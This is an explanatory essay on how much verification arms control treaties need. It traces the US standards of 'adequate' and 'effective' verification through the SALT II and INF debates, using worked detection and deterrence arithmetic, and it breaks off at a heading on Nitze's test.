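# How much verification a treaty needs: adequate verification, effective verification and the militarily significant violation

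## Why no treaty is perfectly verified, and what a standard has to settle

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, and the states that sign them seldom trust one another. Verification is the process by which one party judges whether another is keeping its obligations. In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means" (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). The United States and the Soviet Union then spent decades disagreeing about how much verification a treaty needs. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called verification "the critical element" of arms control in 1976, while a Soviet delegate in 1981 wanted it only "on the scale that is truly necessary". *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quotes both remarks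 and finds no logical contradiction between them. That seems right, but it leaves open what scale is truly necessary. The question still matters because, as *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* notes, by April 2026 the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals had expired with nothing to replace it.

No treaty is "100% verifiable", according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress. Some forbidden activity may go unnoticed, either permanently or until it has already become a problem. So a government that wants a treaty has to decide how much undetected cheating it can accept, and for how long.

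### From a photograph to a finding

Monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing. Much of this information comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and listening stations, working from outside the other side's territory. States would run these systems with or without a treaty, but a treaty can add a promise by each party not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. On-site inspection, by contrast, exists only where a treaty provides for it. Foreign inspectors visit a missile base or a factory, or watch its gates, under rules that both sides have accepted.

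Verification begins with monitoring and ends in a judgement. Analysts first sort the images and signals, compare sources and try to resolve ambiguities. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence shows compliance, a step that the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially political rather than technical. The evidence often does not compel a finding of violation. The SIPRI book gives an example from SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which forbade certain changes of more than 5 per cent in a missile's throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can carry). If the other side tests a modified missile and the available instruments can establish a 5 per cent change with only about 50 per cent confidence, nobody yet knows whether there has been a violation, even though the monitoring has worked as well as it can.

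A treaty can be unverifiable even with good monitoring, because inspectors need a clear rule to compare the facts with. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 committed the United States and Russia to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012. When they signed it, the two countries were still exchanging data and inspectors under an earlier treaty, START. But the Moscow Treaty contained no agreed definition of which warheads counted, so each side declared its own number and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, neither could confirm the other's. The limit also applied only on that date, so neither side could violate it earlier.

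The fear behind most verification debates is breakout, a rapid move beyond a treaty's limits, often prepared in secret. American negotiators designed much of START's verification with breakout in mind. They did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before the treaty took effect, and they worried that some might be in storage, uncounted.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government reading ambiguous evidence can miss a real violation or accuse a party that has done nothing wrong. SIPRI calls the tension between these mistakes an "unavoidable trade-off". Analysts who make their instruments and procedures more sensitive will catch more cheating but also flag more innocent events.

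Detecting violations sooner can mean raising many more false alarms, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose analysts review a country every month. They flag hidden production in 30 per cent of the months in which it is going on, and they wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent months. If the months are independent, they have a 66 per cent chance of catching a violator within three months and an 11 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm about a compliant country within a year. If they lower their threshold so that they flag 60 per cent of guilty months and 5 per cent of innocent ones, the chance of catching the violator within three months rises to 94 per cent, but the yearly chance of a false alarm rises to 46 per cent.

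When a government makes a false accusation, or one that may be true but that it cannot prove, its later accusations become less credible. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to persuade its allies. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, writes that many of them concluded that America could not keep its evidence straight, and that this was one reason later American charges met with doubt.

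More or better information can reduce both errors, but the inspected country has to disclose it. Inspectors who count warheads on a missile also learn other things about the missile and the base. Reluctance to disclose such information has shaped treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, and in 1963 settled for a ban that left underground testing legal.

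What counts as intrusion depends partly on habit. SIPRI compares a state under satellite surveillance to a householder whose watchers photograph his property from the air, monitor his telephone and post, and question his visitors as they leave. Diplomats would call all of this "non-intrusive" because nobody has set foot on his land. States have come to tolerate some kinds of watching but not others, so how hard it is to reach a given level of confidence depends on their tolerance as well as on the technology.

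### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé's *After Detection—What?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1961) examines what happens once a government has good evidence and finds a violation. Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had already worked out the argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Most of the debate at the time was about how to detect cheating. Iklé argued that detection alone deters nobody, because a state thinking of cheating also considers what will follow if it is caught, and it may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

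He considered the possible reactions to a violation and found most of them weak. The public around the world soon forgets. Economic and political sanctions would influence a cautious violator more than a reckless one, and the injured state might not impose them if it cared more about protecting other policies than about responding to a violation that had already happened. That left military measures, which he divided into two kinds. Restorative measures put the injured state back where it would have been without a treaty. Punitive measures go further, for example through a lasting increase in military spending, so that the violator ends up worse off than if it had complied.

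Iklé thought restorative measures a poor deterrent because the cheat could see the bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose a cheat gains G if it gets away with a violation and loses C if the other side detects the violation and responds. If p is the probability of detection and r is the probability that a response follows detection, the cheat's expected return is (1 − pr)G − prC. Cheating therefore loses on average only if pr is greater than G/(G + C). A purely restorative response takes away the gain but adds no penalty, so C is zero and pr would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible.

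The same expression shows how much rests on the response. Detection and response enter only as a product. Perfect sensors and a government that answers half the time deter exactly as much as sensors that work half the time and a government that always answers. (This is a simplification. A cheat may also fear exposure for its own sake, which gives detection some weight even if no answer follows.)

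Many American analysts of the 1970s and 1980s did think that r was low. According to the Congressional Research Service, they believed the United States would lack either the forces or the will to answer Soviet violations, so the treaties were a bad bargain however closely it monitored them. Roberts is less pessimistic, pointing to institutions that Iklé did not foresee, such as standing commissions for compliance disputes and a role for the UN Security Council. He also cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci's view that sanctions helped to move North Korea in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. Yet Roberts makes the outcome depend on whether the major powers care enough to cooperate, which is much the same worry that the earlier analysts had. Iklé said that a state wanting to deter violations must be ready for a "double sacrifice", a heavier defence burden and the risk of a sharper arms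 race, which a commission cannot make for it.

### The timing condition

An answer also has to come soon enough. The best-known American standard, associated with the negotiator Paul Nitze, asks whether a government would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. The phrase "in time" contains a small sum:

**detection time + decision time + response time < time to significance**

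Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the other side has evidence of it. Decision time is how long a government takes to decide what the evidence means and what to do. Response time is how long it then needs to field a countermeasure. Together, these three periods must fit within the time to significance, which runs from the start of the violation until it is large enough to matter militarily.

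Suppose a state secretly builds 5 missiles a month, and the other party regards 100 extra missiles as significant. The violation becomes significant after 100 ÷ 5 = 20 months. The other party's intelligence analysts find the plant after 8 months, when there are 40 missiles. Their government takes another 4 months to decide on a countermeasure and 12 months to field it. The countermeasure arrives after 24 months, when the state has 120 extra missiles, so the treaty fails the standard. If the analysts find the plant after 3 months instead, the countermeasure arrives after 19 months, when the state has 95 extra missiles, and the treaty passes with one month to spare. Other things equal, the analysts have to find the plant in less than 4 months.

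Better sensors are only one way to change the result, as some variations on the same case show.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Response | Total (months) | Time to significance (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 8 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 20 | Fails |
| Faster detection | 3 | 4 | 12 | 19 | 20 | Passes |
| Slow detection, countermeasure partly prepared in advance | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 20 | Passes |
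| Faster detection, hesitant government | 3 | 9 | 12 | 24 | 20 | Fails |
| Faster detection, 60 missiles count as significant | 3 | 4 | 12 | 19 | 12 | Fails |
| Faster detection, 10 missiles a month | 3 | 4 | 12 | 19 | 10 | Fails |

Of the four inputs, only detection time depends on the sensing system, which here includes inspectors and analysts. If a hesitant government takes 9 months to decide and 12 to respond, the total already exceeds 20 months, so the treaty would not pass even with instant detection. A treaty can still pass with slow sensors if the government keeps a production line ready to shorten its response time.

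Decision time depends partly on evidence and partly on politics. *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* (Bonin, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by four US national laboratories that measured the time to detect a discrepancy separately from the time to become confident of its size. The gap matters because a first hint may be enough to start an inquiry but far from enough to justify a new missile programme. Governments may also want to ask the other side for an explanation before they respond, which is prudent but takes time.

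The time to significance is the least technical of the four. The violator partly controls it through its rate of production, and breakout is an attempt to shorten it. If a state stockpiles parts for 100 missiles and then assembles them within 5 months, the other parties have only those 5 months to detect the violation and respond, unless someone notices the parts earlier.

A standard also has to set the threshold at which a violation matters, and no instrument can measure that. An extra 100 missiles might alarm a country that has 150 of its own but hardly worry one that has 2,000 safely at sea. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that the United States no longer sized its forces against the Russian threat and would make its reductions whatever Russia did. The Congressional Research Service observes that, on that view, even a Russian failure to reduce would have given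 Washington no reason to add forces. The threshold had moved a very long way because Washington had changed its mind about Russia. A treaty with many parties may have no common threshold. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

### What the executive must tell Congress

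American law requires the executive branch to record some of these judgements. In *Public Law 95-108* (1977), the U.S. Congress declared "adequate verification" an "indispensable part" of any arms control agreement and told the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to report on whether proposals met that test. The Secretary of State now has this duty. Under the U.S. Code, the chairman or the senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can demand a report on how far the elements of a proposal "are capable of being verified". The Secretary must assume that the other side could use every concealment method the agreement does not expressly prohibit, and could change its standard practices to make verification harder.

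That is a demanding assumption, but it applies only to detection time. The Congressional Research Service stresses that an assessment of verifiability is not a statement that the United States can or would respond to a violation. Other provisions cover what follows detection. The Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the President if he has substantial reason to believe that foreign activity poses a significant threat and may breach a treaty, and if the latest compliance report to Congress has not covered the case. It also calls for an assessment of the actions "necessary to compensate" for violations that persist from one compliance report to the next.

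## SALT II: adequate verification and the attack on it

The American standard of "adequate verification" dates from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1969. President Richard Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the American delegation, according to Allan Krass's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of a 1985 SIPRI book. Verification had hardly been an issue in earlier treaties. Remote sensors could check the 1963 test ban with high confidence, and nobody thought it very important to check the 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit. Verification mattered more in SALT because the talks dealt with the missiles and submarines on which each side's security rested.

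Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty was adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk or affected the strategic balance, early enough for the United States to "respond effectively". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that officials should weigh how hostile the two states were, how dangerous a violation would be, how easily the other side could answer it, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. When Congress wrote the requirement into law in 1977, the House suggested the word "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it thought it less ambiguous.

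### Harold Brown's double bind

Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, gave the best-known defence of the standard in his 1979 testimony on SALT II. He told the Senate that a "double bind" deterred Soviet cheating. Any cheating that escaped detection would have to be "on so small a scale that it would not be militarily significant", and so hardly worth the political risk, while anything large enough to affect the military balance would be detected in time for the United States to act.

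Brown's argument requires violations to become visible before they become militarily important. Whether they do depends on Soviet concealment and American sensors, but also on how many missiles it takes to matter, as a toy model shows. Suppose each hidden missile independently gives the other side a 1 per cent chance of finding the whole programme. A programme of 10 missiles then has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, 50 missiles have 39 per cent, 100 have 63 per cent and 300 have 95 per cent. If a violation begins to matter at 300 missiles, a cheat has only a 5 per cent chance of building a militarily useful force undetected, but if it begins to matter at 50, the chance is 61 per cent.

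Brown did not promise certainty. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a Congressional Research Service paper, cites his testimony to explain that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it sounded absolute. They instead graded the adequacy of verification by level of confidence, from high through moderate to very low. One senator disliked this modest standard and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband told her he was "adequately faithful". Brown replied that in both cases it would "depend upon the alternative offered".

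### Counting silos instead of warheads

The SALT agreements limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles, rather than warheads. The 1972 Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), when the Soviet Union had about 1,618 and the United States 1,054. SALT II set a combined ceiling of 2,250 launchers and heavy bombers for each side, and lower limits within it, including 820 launchers for ICBMs that carry several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs.

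The treaty limited launchers because satellites could see them. A silo is a large hole in the ground with construction work around it, and a missile submarine is more than 300 feet long and comes out of a known shipyard. But once a missile is in its silo, nobody outside can tell how many warheads it carries. Counting warheads directly would have required on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union refused. Lowenthal says the launcher limits partly reflected what American monitoring could and could not do.

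SALT II's negotiators worked around the gap with counting rules. If either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as carrying the largest number of warheads seen in tests. The Soviet SS-18 counted as 10 warheads, the SS-19 as 6 and the SS-17 as 4. American radar had already tracked the test flights, so inspectors did not have to look inside a silo.

The counting rules assigned each missile a number of warheads without establishing how many it carried. The American Minuteman III counted as 7 warheads though the United States said it carried 3, so a force of 550 would count as 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650. The rules could also undercount. The SS-18 counted as 10 warheads, but the Soviet Union had reportedly tested it in a way that allowed it to release 14. Across 308 missiles, that difference comes to 1,232 warheads, which the Soviet Union could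 have added without building any new silos.

In July 1979, *The Battle Over Verification* (Bennett and Kupperman, 1979) presented both sides of the ratification debate. Paul Bennett, an arms control specialist with the Union of Concerned Scientists, noted that SALT's critics generally skipped over launchers because satellites counted them so well. Charles Kupperman, a defence analyst with the Committee on the Present Danger, objected that SALT put no limit on how many missiles and warheads the Soviet Union could make and store. These claims are compatible, because the treaty was easiest to verify where it limited launchers, the most visible part of a weapon, and spare missiles in storage were harder to see. SALT II did ban equipment for rapidly reloading silos and the storage of extra missiles at launch sites, but Lowenthal reports that American intelligence agencies still disagreed about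 how quickly the Soviets could reload.

### A one-in-sixteen chance of escape

The most explicit attempt to put a probability on adequacy came from mock Senate hearings on SALT II, which a seminar of Ohio academics staged in June 1979 while Carter and Brezhnev met in Vienna. Thomas Milburn, a psychologist, and Kenneth Watman, a doctoral candidate in political science, prepared the testimony on verification, which appeared as the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979).

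Milburn and Watman defined adequacy as the level of verification that makes the chance of timely discovery "high enough to deter a significant violation". This differs slightly from the official formula, under which officials promised that the United States would detect serious cheating in time. Milburn and Watman asked only that the odds discourage a potential cheat. Odds well short of certainty can do that, though how far short is hard to say. Krass observes in the SIPRI chapter that a government worried about being cheated may want 90 per cent assurance of detection, while one that considers the cheat's fear of being caught may settle for 30.

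They also set a low bar for evidence. They wrote that the United States did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, since an ambiguous sign would justify a question and the Soviet answer would also be evidence. Confidence would rise or fall depending on how frank the answer was. Such a low bar produces more false alarms, but a mistaken question does much less harm than a mistaken accusation.

Their calculation concerns a new type of weapon. A new missile goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States had a fair to excellent chance of seeing every stage except research. Suppose, as a worst case, that each of the other four stages has only a 0.5 chance of detection. The programme escapes entirely only if it escapes four times:

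**0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625**

That is one chance in 16, which they give as .06. A major programme takes at least ten years from research to deployment, so they concluded that timely warning was extremely likely.

The multiplication is valid only if the stages are independent, so that hiding one makes the next no more likely to stay hidden. That is doubtful, because the same government hides all four stages from many of the same satellites. Kupperman pointed out in his half of the Bennett and Kupperman exchange that the Soviet Union had acquired the technical manual of the KH-11, reportedly the most advanced American photographic satellite, and so knew what it could see on each pass. That knowledge helps a cheat at every stage. Suppose Soviet concealment is equally likely to be good, which leaves a 0.2 chance of detection at each stage, or poor, which leaves 0.8. The average is still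 0.5 per stage, but the chance of escaping detection at all four rises from about 0.06 to 0.21. If a single common factor determines whether all four stages are detected or all are missed, the chance of escape is 0.5.

An American analyst who first notices a new missile at deployment may be detecting it too late. If it must be discovered before deployment begins, only the three earlier stages count, and the chance of missing it doubles.

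| Assumption | Chance of no useful detection |
|---|---|
| Four independent stages, 0.5 each (Milburn and Watman) | 0.06 |
| Four independent stages, 0.3 each | 0.24 |
| Four stages, concealment good or poor throughout | 0.21 |
| Four stages, one factor decides all of them | 0.50 |
| Detection must come before deployment | 0.13 |
| Existing weapon, production and deployment only | 0.25 |

In one respect the calculation is too cautious, because testing is a long series of events. Brown testified that a weapon needs 20 to 30 test flights before its owner can rely on it. If each flight had only a 10 per cent chance of revealing the programme, and the flights were independent, the chance that 20 flights would reveal it would be 88 per cent. The sensors that track test flights are also fairly varied, with radars in several countries, ships near the impact areas, and satellites that detect the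 heat of the exhaust. For a wholly new missile, then, Milburn and Watman's conclusion is probably right even though their arithmetic is too simple.

It is much weaker for a weapon that already exists. A state that secretly builds more of a proven missile does not need to develop or flight-test it. Under the same assumptions, two stages remain and the chance of escaping detection is 0.25, four times as high as for a new missile. Milburn and Watman did not make this calculation, but they acknowledged that very small violations might go undetected and, "to be conservative," allowed that the Soviet Union could covertly deploy 100 ICBMs of an existing type.

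The Mershon Center paper did not explain why 100 extra ICBMs would be insignificant. Under the treaty's counting rules, 100 SS-19s would carry 600 warheads and 100 SS-18s would carry 1,000. The extra missiles would equal 4 per cent of the ceiling of 2,250, but 12 per cent of the 820 launchers allowed for ICBMs with MIRVs. Perhaps they would not have changed what either side could do in a war, but the paper needed to argue this, and better sensors could not have shown it.

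The paper has other weaknesses. Skilful camouflage could probably hide changes that gave the Soviet Backfire bomber a longer range, and nobody could verify the range of a cruise missile, since its owner need not test it at full distance. On cruise missiles, Milburn and Watman replied that the Soviet Union was about ten years behind, so the problem was Moscow's. Bennett said much the same. The Soviet lag was a reason to accept the treaty for the few years it would last, but it had nothing to do with verification.

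Iklé's question about what follows detection applies here too. If the chance of discovery is 94 per cent, as in the four-stage sum, and the government that discovers the cheating is certain to respond, a cheater should expect to lose overall even if the penalty is only about a fifteenth of the gain. If that government responds only half the time, the penalty has to exceed the gain for the cheater to expect a loss. Milburn and Watman listed possible penalties, from lost trade to American withdrawal from the treaty, and largely assumed that Washington would impose them.

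### Small violations that add up

Critics of SALT generally warned that small violations could add up, not that Moscow would secretly build a thousand missiles. In a February 1978 report to the Senate, the State Department conceded that some cheating might go undetected but said that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to alter the nuclear balance. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) replied that this assurance did little to address incremental violations and "the cumulative effect these might have on the strategic balance".

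This criticism is partly right. If the significance of each breach is judged separately, the Soviet Union could add 100 missiles in five breaches of 20, each of which passes the test, even though the 100 together would have failed it. The sensible repair is to apply the threshold to the total. Brown's double bind may still hold in that case, because a large programme assembled in small pieces still leaves many traces. It is weaker if the pieces are of different kinds, say a few extra missiles, a somewhat better radar and a bomber with more range, because different analysts would be watching each of them and nobody has an agreed way of adding them up.

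The Heritage Foundation drew its evidence from Soviet conduct under the 1972 agreements. By 1976 the Soviet Union was due to have dismantled 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines, but it was late with 41 of them. It admitted this before Washington raised the matter and agreed to send no more missile submarines to sea trials until it had caught up. It also replaced a light missile of about 69 cubic metres with one of about 100. The United States had said it would treat any missile that large as heavy, but only in a unilateral statement that the Soviet side had declined to accept, so the replacement was not a violation. A Soviet air-defence radar also appeared to track ballistic missiles during tests, which the treaty on missile defences forbade. The activity stopped soon after the Americans complained, but the Heritage Foundation believed that the tests already conducted,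 more than a dozen, were enough to give Moscow the information it wanted.

Milburn and Watman found the same record reassuring, since American questions had led either to a satisfactory explanation or to an end to the activity. Both readings have some merit. All these cases came to light, so they are poor evidence that American monitoring was failing. The radar case better supports an argument about how long Washington took to decide on a response. If the account is right, analysts saw the tests, but Washington complained too late to prevent the Soviet Union from learning from them.

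### The lost stations in Iran

In early 1979, after the revolution in Iran, the United States lost its monitoring stations there, which had tracked Soviet missile tests. Their radars and listening equipment could follow missiles at low altitude, soon after launch, and the remaining stations in Turkey were older and farther away. For several months, the argument over verifying SALT II centred on the lost stations.

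Bennett and Kupperman disagreed about how much the loss of the listening stations in Iran mattered. Bennett considered it an inconvenience. Satellites still photographed test missiles on the ground, and a radar in the Aleutian Islands still tracked the descending warheads closely enough for analysts to calculate throw-weight. The United States could improve the Turkish stations, fly U-2 aircraft, launch small rockets to shadow the tests and, in time, put enough listening satellites in orbit to do without ground stations. Kupperman said that the loss had virtually eliminated the American ability to verify the power of Soviet boosters, the efficiency of their propulsion and their throw-weight. He called the replacements stopgaps and noted that Turkey would not let the U-2s use its airspace without Soviet permission.

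The stations in Iran mattered a great deal for monitoring some SALT II limits and hardly at all for others. They had not been used to count silos or submarines, but they helped monitor qualitative rules, such as the 5 per cent limit on changes to a missile. Analysts estimate throw-weight largely from telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios back to its makers during a test, and they need to follow the flight from launch to re-entry. Milburn and Watman argued that verification requires less information than military intelligence does, because a treaty monitor needs to know only the characteristics that the treaty limits. Their argument partly answers the general alarm over Iran, but it doesn't answer Kupperman's objection, because throw-weight was one of those characteristics.

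The Soviet Union could also encrypt its telemetry. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and each side had to judge for itself when it did. Lowenthal reports that American officials denied that Soviet encryption had yet impeded verification. A government that disagreed with the other's judgment could complain to the Standing Consultative Commission, a US-Soviet body that negotiated over such questions but did not rule on them.

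### Hiding well enough to leave no trace

Concealment worried the critics more than any single gap in coverage. Kupperman wrote that satellites cannot see through a roof or canvas and that bad weather limits them. The Heritage Foundation described canvas and planking over large parts of a Soviet submarine yard, and a net over a missile silo at a test range in early 1977. The Soviets removed the net after the Americans objected. The Interim Agreement prohibited deliberate concealment but exempted existing construction practices, and the Soviets said that covering their shipyards was a long-standing practice.

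Supporters answered that a cover would itself arouse suspicion. According to the Mershon Center paper, infra-red and other sensors could reveal much of what went on inside a building, and where they could not, they would at least show that somebody was hiding something. This argument is stronger for a new net over a known silo than for an ordinary shed, which looks like many others in the country. Some of the public reassurance was also careless. Bennett wrote that American satellites could capture details as small as a golf ball, while Milburn and Watman put the atmospheric limit at between six inches and a foot.

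Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance specialist, made the most radical objection in a 1979 work for the Heritage Foundation: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." He added that American intelligence had done well against Soviet missiles because the Soviets had not made its task impossible. Past success therefore did not show how well the same methods would work against a serious effort to hide.

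Krass replied that Katz's "theorem", as people called it, is a tautology. Anything that nobody has found is by definition well hidden, so no evidence could count for or against the statement. He thought repeating it served only to keep up suspicion. He compared the demand that a monitoring system prove a state has never cheated to Othello's demand that Desdemona prove she had never been unfaithful, because neither demand can be met.

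Krass is right about the logic, but Katz had a point that still holds. A list of detected violations doesn't show how many were missed, and 5 discoveries are compatible with 5 violations or with 50. The value of an empty record depends on how likely the monitors were to find a violation if there was one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a secret Soviet programme, and years pass without any sign of it. If American monitoring had a 94 per cent chance of finding such a programme, the official should now put the chance that it exists at about 1.5 per cent. If monitoring had only a 25 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 16 per cent. Finding nothing is therefore evidence of compliance, but it may be weak evidence, and those who trusted the sensors had to show why their detection rate would hold up against an adversary trying to evade them.

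If the doubt is taken further than this, no treaty can satisfy it. Krass recalls the American scare of the late 1950s over a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, when some leading figures took the lack of evidence that the Soviets were deploying missiles as a sign that they were about to start.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

When Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, SALT II was still unratified. His administration dropped the word "adequate" and would accept only treaties that were effectively verifiable. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained this standard in two principles, which the SIPRI chapter quotes. First, American negotiators would choose strategically significant limits and then devise whatever measures were necessary to verify them, rather than continue to confine themselves to limits that satellites and other national technical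 means could check. Second, they would seek provisions that would allow timely detection of actual threats and also "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing".

In practice, the main addition was on-site inspection. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), another Heritage Foundation paper, equates the change from "adequate" to "effective" verification with this emphasis on inspection. By August 1987, in talks on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators were asking Moscow to exchange detailed data, let inspectors check the data and watch the destruction of missiles, and accept some short-notice visits.

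The United States had been asking for inspectors for decades. In a Canadian compilation that Krass cites, 20 of the 22 American verification proposals included some intrusive form of monitoring. Nixon, Ford and Carter had settled for limits that satellites could check, but the Reagan administration said it would not do without inspectors.

Dewey acknowledges that inspection has limits. Inspectors who watch one missile factory learn little if the Soviets are making missiles at another. Intermediate-range missiles are small and can be made in small factories, and the Soviet Union had plenty of room to hide both. Inspection also applies to both sides. William Colby, a former CIA director, doubted that Lockheed would like to see "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works", the plant that developed American spy planes.

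More broadly, Dewey argues that officials in the 1970s relied on assumptions that were all false. In Dewey's account, they supposed that the mere possibility of detection deterred violations, that no rational state would risk so important a treaty, and that undetected violations were "irrelevant" because the advantage would be trivial. They also equated the ability to observe with the ability to detect cheating, and expected the Standing Consultative Commission to settle complaints. Dewey cites a new Soviet missile, the SS-25, and the radar at Krasnoyarsk as the most serious evidence against these assumptions.

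The United States detected both of these violations, however. They count against the assumptions about deterrence and the commission, since Moscow went ahead and complaints achieved little, but they do not show that undetected violations matter. Dewey's evidence on that point consists of things American intelligence still did not know in 1987, such as whether the SS-18 carried 10 warheads or 14 or more. Such uncertainties could be large, as the 1,232 warheads above suggest, but they do not establish that a violation occurred. They also leave open whether 1,232 extra warheads would matter to a country with thousands of its own.

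A better argument that undetected cheating can matter rests on arithmetic that both camps accepted. Reagan proposed to cut each side to 850 long-range ballistic missiles. A hidden force of 100 is about 4 per cent of the 2,250 launchers and bombers allowed by SALT II, but nearly 12 per cent of 850 missiles. Lowenthal notes that analysts had defended SALT by saying that forces were too large for undetectable cheating to upset the balance, and that this defence weakens as forces shrink. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, had made the general point in a well-known 1961 curve, which shows the amount of inspection rising as the number of weapons falls.

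Krass doubted that Wiesner's curve described anything real. It assumes that two states trust each other no more after years of disarming together than they did at the start. It had also failed as a forecast, because it implied that demands for verification should have eased as the number of weapons grew substantially after 1961, but they had become stricter. His objection concerns how much suspicion governments feel, however, and does not refute the point that a fixed number of hidden missiles makes up more of a small force than of a large one.

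### What the argument was about

Krass explained the change in wording by describing three attitudes to verification, using labels borrowed from another analyst. The "substantive" school worries only about militarily significant violations, and Brown's double bind reflects this view. "Legalists" care about every breach, because a state that tolerates small ones loses credibility when it objects to large ones. The "metaphysical" school, in which Krass placed Katz, presumes that the Soviet Union is cheating and asks it to prove otherwise. The administrations of the 1970s mixed the substantive and legalistic attitudes. Krass thought the Reagan administration was somewhere between the legalistic and the metaphysical.

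He preferred the substantive approach, partly because it puts less strain on the monitors and raises fewer false alarms. He also found the legalists inconsistent, because they treated a treaty as a contract but often presumed Soviet guilt, which no court would do in a contract case.

The substantive approach had a political weakness, which Brown later admitted. A 1984 proposal for ending the production of nuclear explosives would have counted verification as adequate if it could detect, with reasonable probability, hidden production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. A gain of 1 per cent a year would matter little militarily, but the ten-year total would be enough material for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown, by then out of office, remarked that a president who called that adequate would quite likely find himself on the front page of the *New York Times*.

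The disagreement over verification reflected a deeper one about what nuclear weapons are for. People who thought a secure ability to retaliate was enough could tolerate sizeable shifts in the balance, so few violations alarmed them, while those who thought even a modest lead gave a state political leverage were alarmed much sooner. Paul Nitze, then a leading opponent of SALT II, used the first view against the treaty. He told the Senate that if nothing beyond a minimum deterrent is significant, then none of SALT II's limits is significant either. His argument is a serious problem for anyone who defends a treaty by saying that violations would not matter. The defender can answer that limits have other benefits, such as making the future predictable, but then has to explain why violations would not damage those benefits too.

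Frank Blackaby, SIPRI's director, wrote in his preface to the SIPRI book that "disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all". There is good evidence for this. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the first SALT talks, recalled that Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed to ban MIRVs, though Nixon must have known that they would almost certainly refuse. Kupperman wrote openly that SALT II was a bad agreement and would remain one even if it were wholly verifiable.

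Supporters had motives too. Krass repeats an account in which a member of Henry Kissinger's staff, assigned to project Soviet submarine production during the first SALT talks, understood that he was to make the Soviet proposals fall in the middle of the range. But a motive does not settle whether an argument is sound. Kupperman wanted SALT II to fail, but the Soviet Union had still acquired the KH-11 manual.

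Krass judged the change from "adequate" to "effective" verification "little more than a semantic and symbolic device". He seems to be right about the threshold. Rostow kept the old requirement that the United States detect actual threats in time, and neither Rostow nor his predecessors said how many hidden missiles would amount to a threat. Most of the disagreement over whether SALT II met the standard came from different estimates of Soviet concealment and different views of the military value of an extra missile, and it would have arisen under either word.

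Rostow's clause about ambiguity did make the standard stricter, however. A treaty that left plenty of room to argue about militarily harmless breaches could meet the 1970s standard but would fail his. The rules on telemetry show the difference. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification. The measures that American negotiators sought in 1987, as Dewey lists them, included a ban on encrypting transmissions from missile tests, so that nobody would have to argue about whether a particular coded signal had impeded verification.

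## The INF Treaty: Nitze's criterion and the missiles that might be hidden

Paul Nitze spent 1979 opposing SALT II. In January 1988 he went back to the Senate to defend the Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), which he had helped negotiate. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed it on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the end of the three-year elimination period, according to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012).

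NATO most wanted to remove the SS-20, a three-warhead Soviet missile carried on a heavy vehicle. SALT had limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count. But a spare SS-20 could be hidden under any large enough roof, where satellites could not be relied on to find it. The debate over INF therefore centered on missiles that the Soviet Union might keep back, and on whether they would matter.

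### Nitze's test, clause by clause

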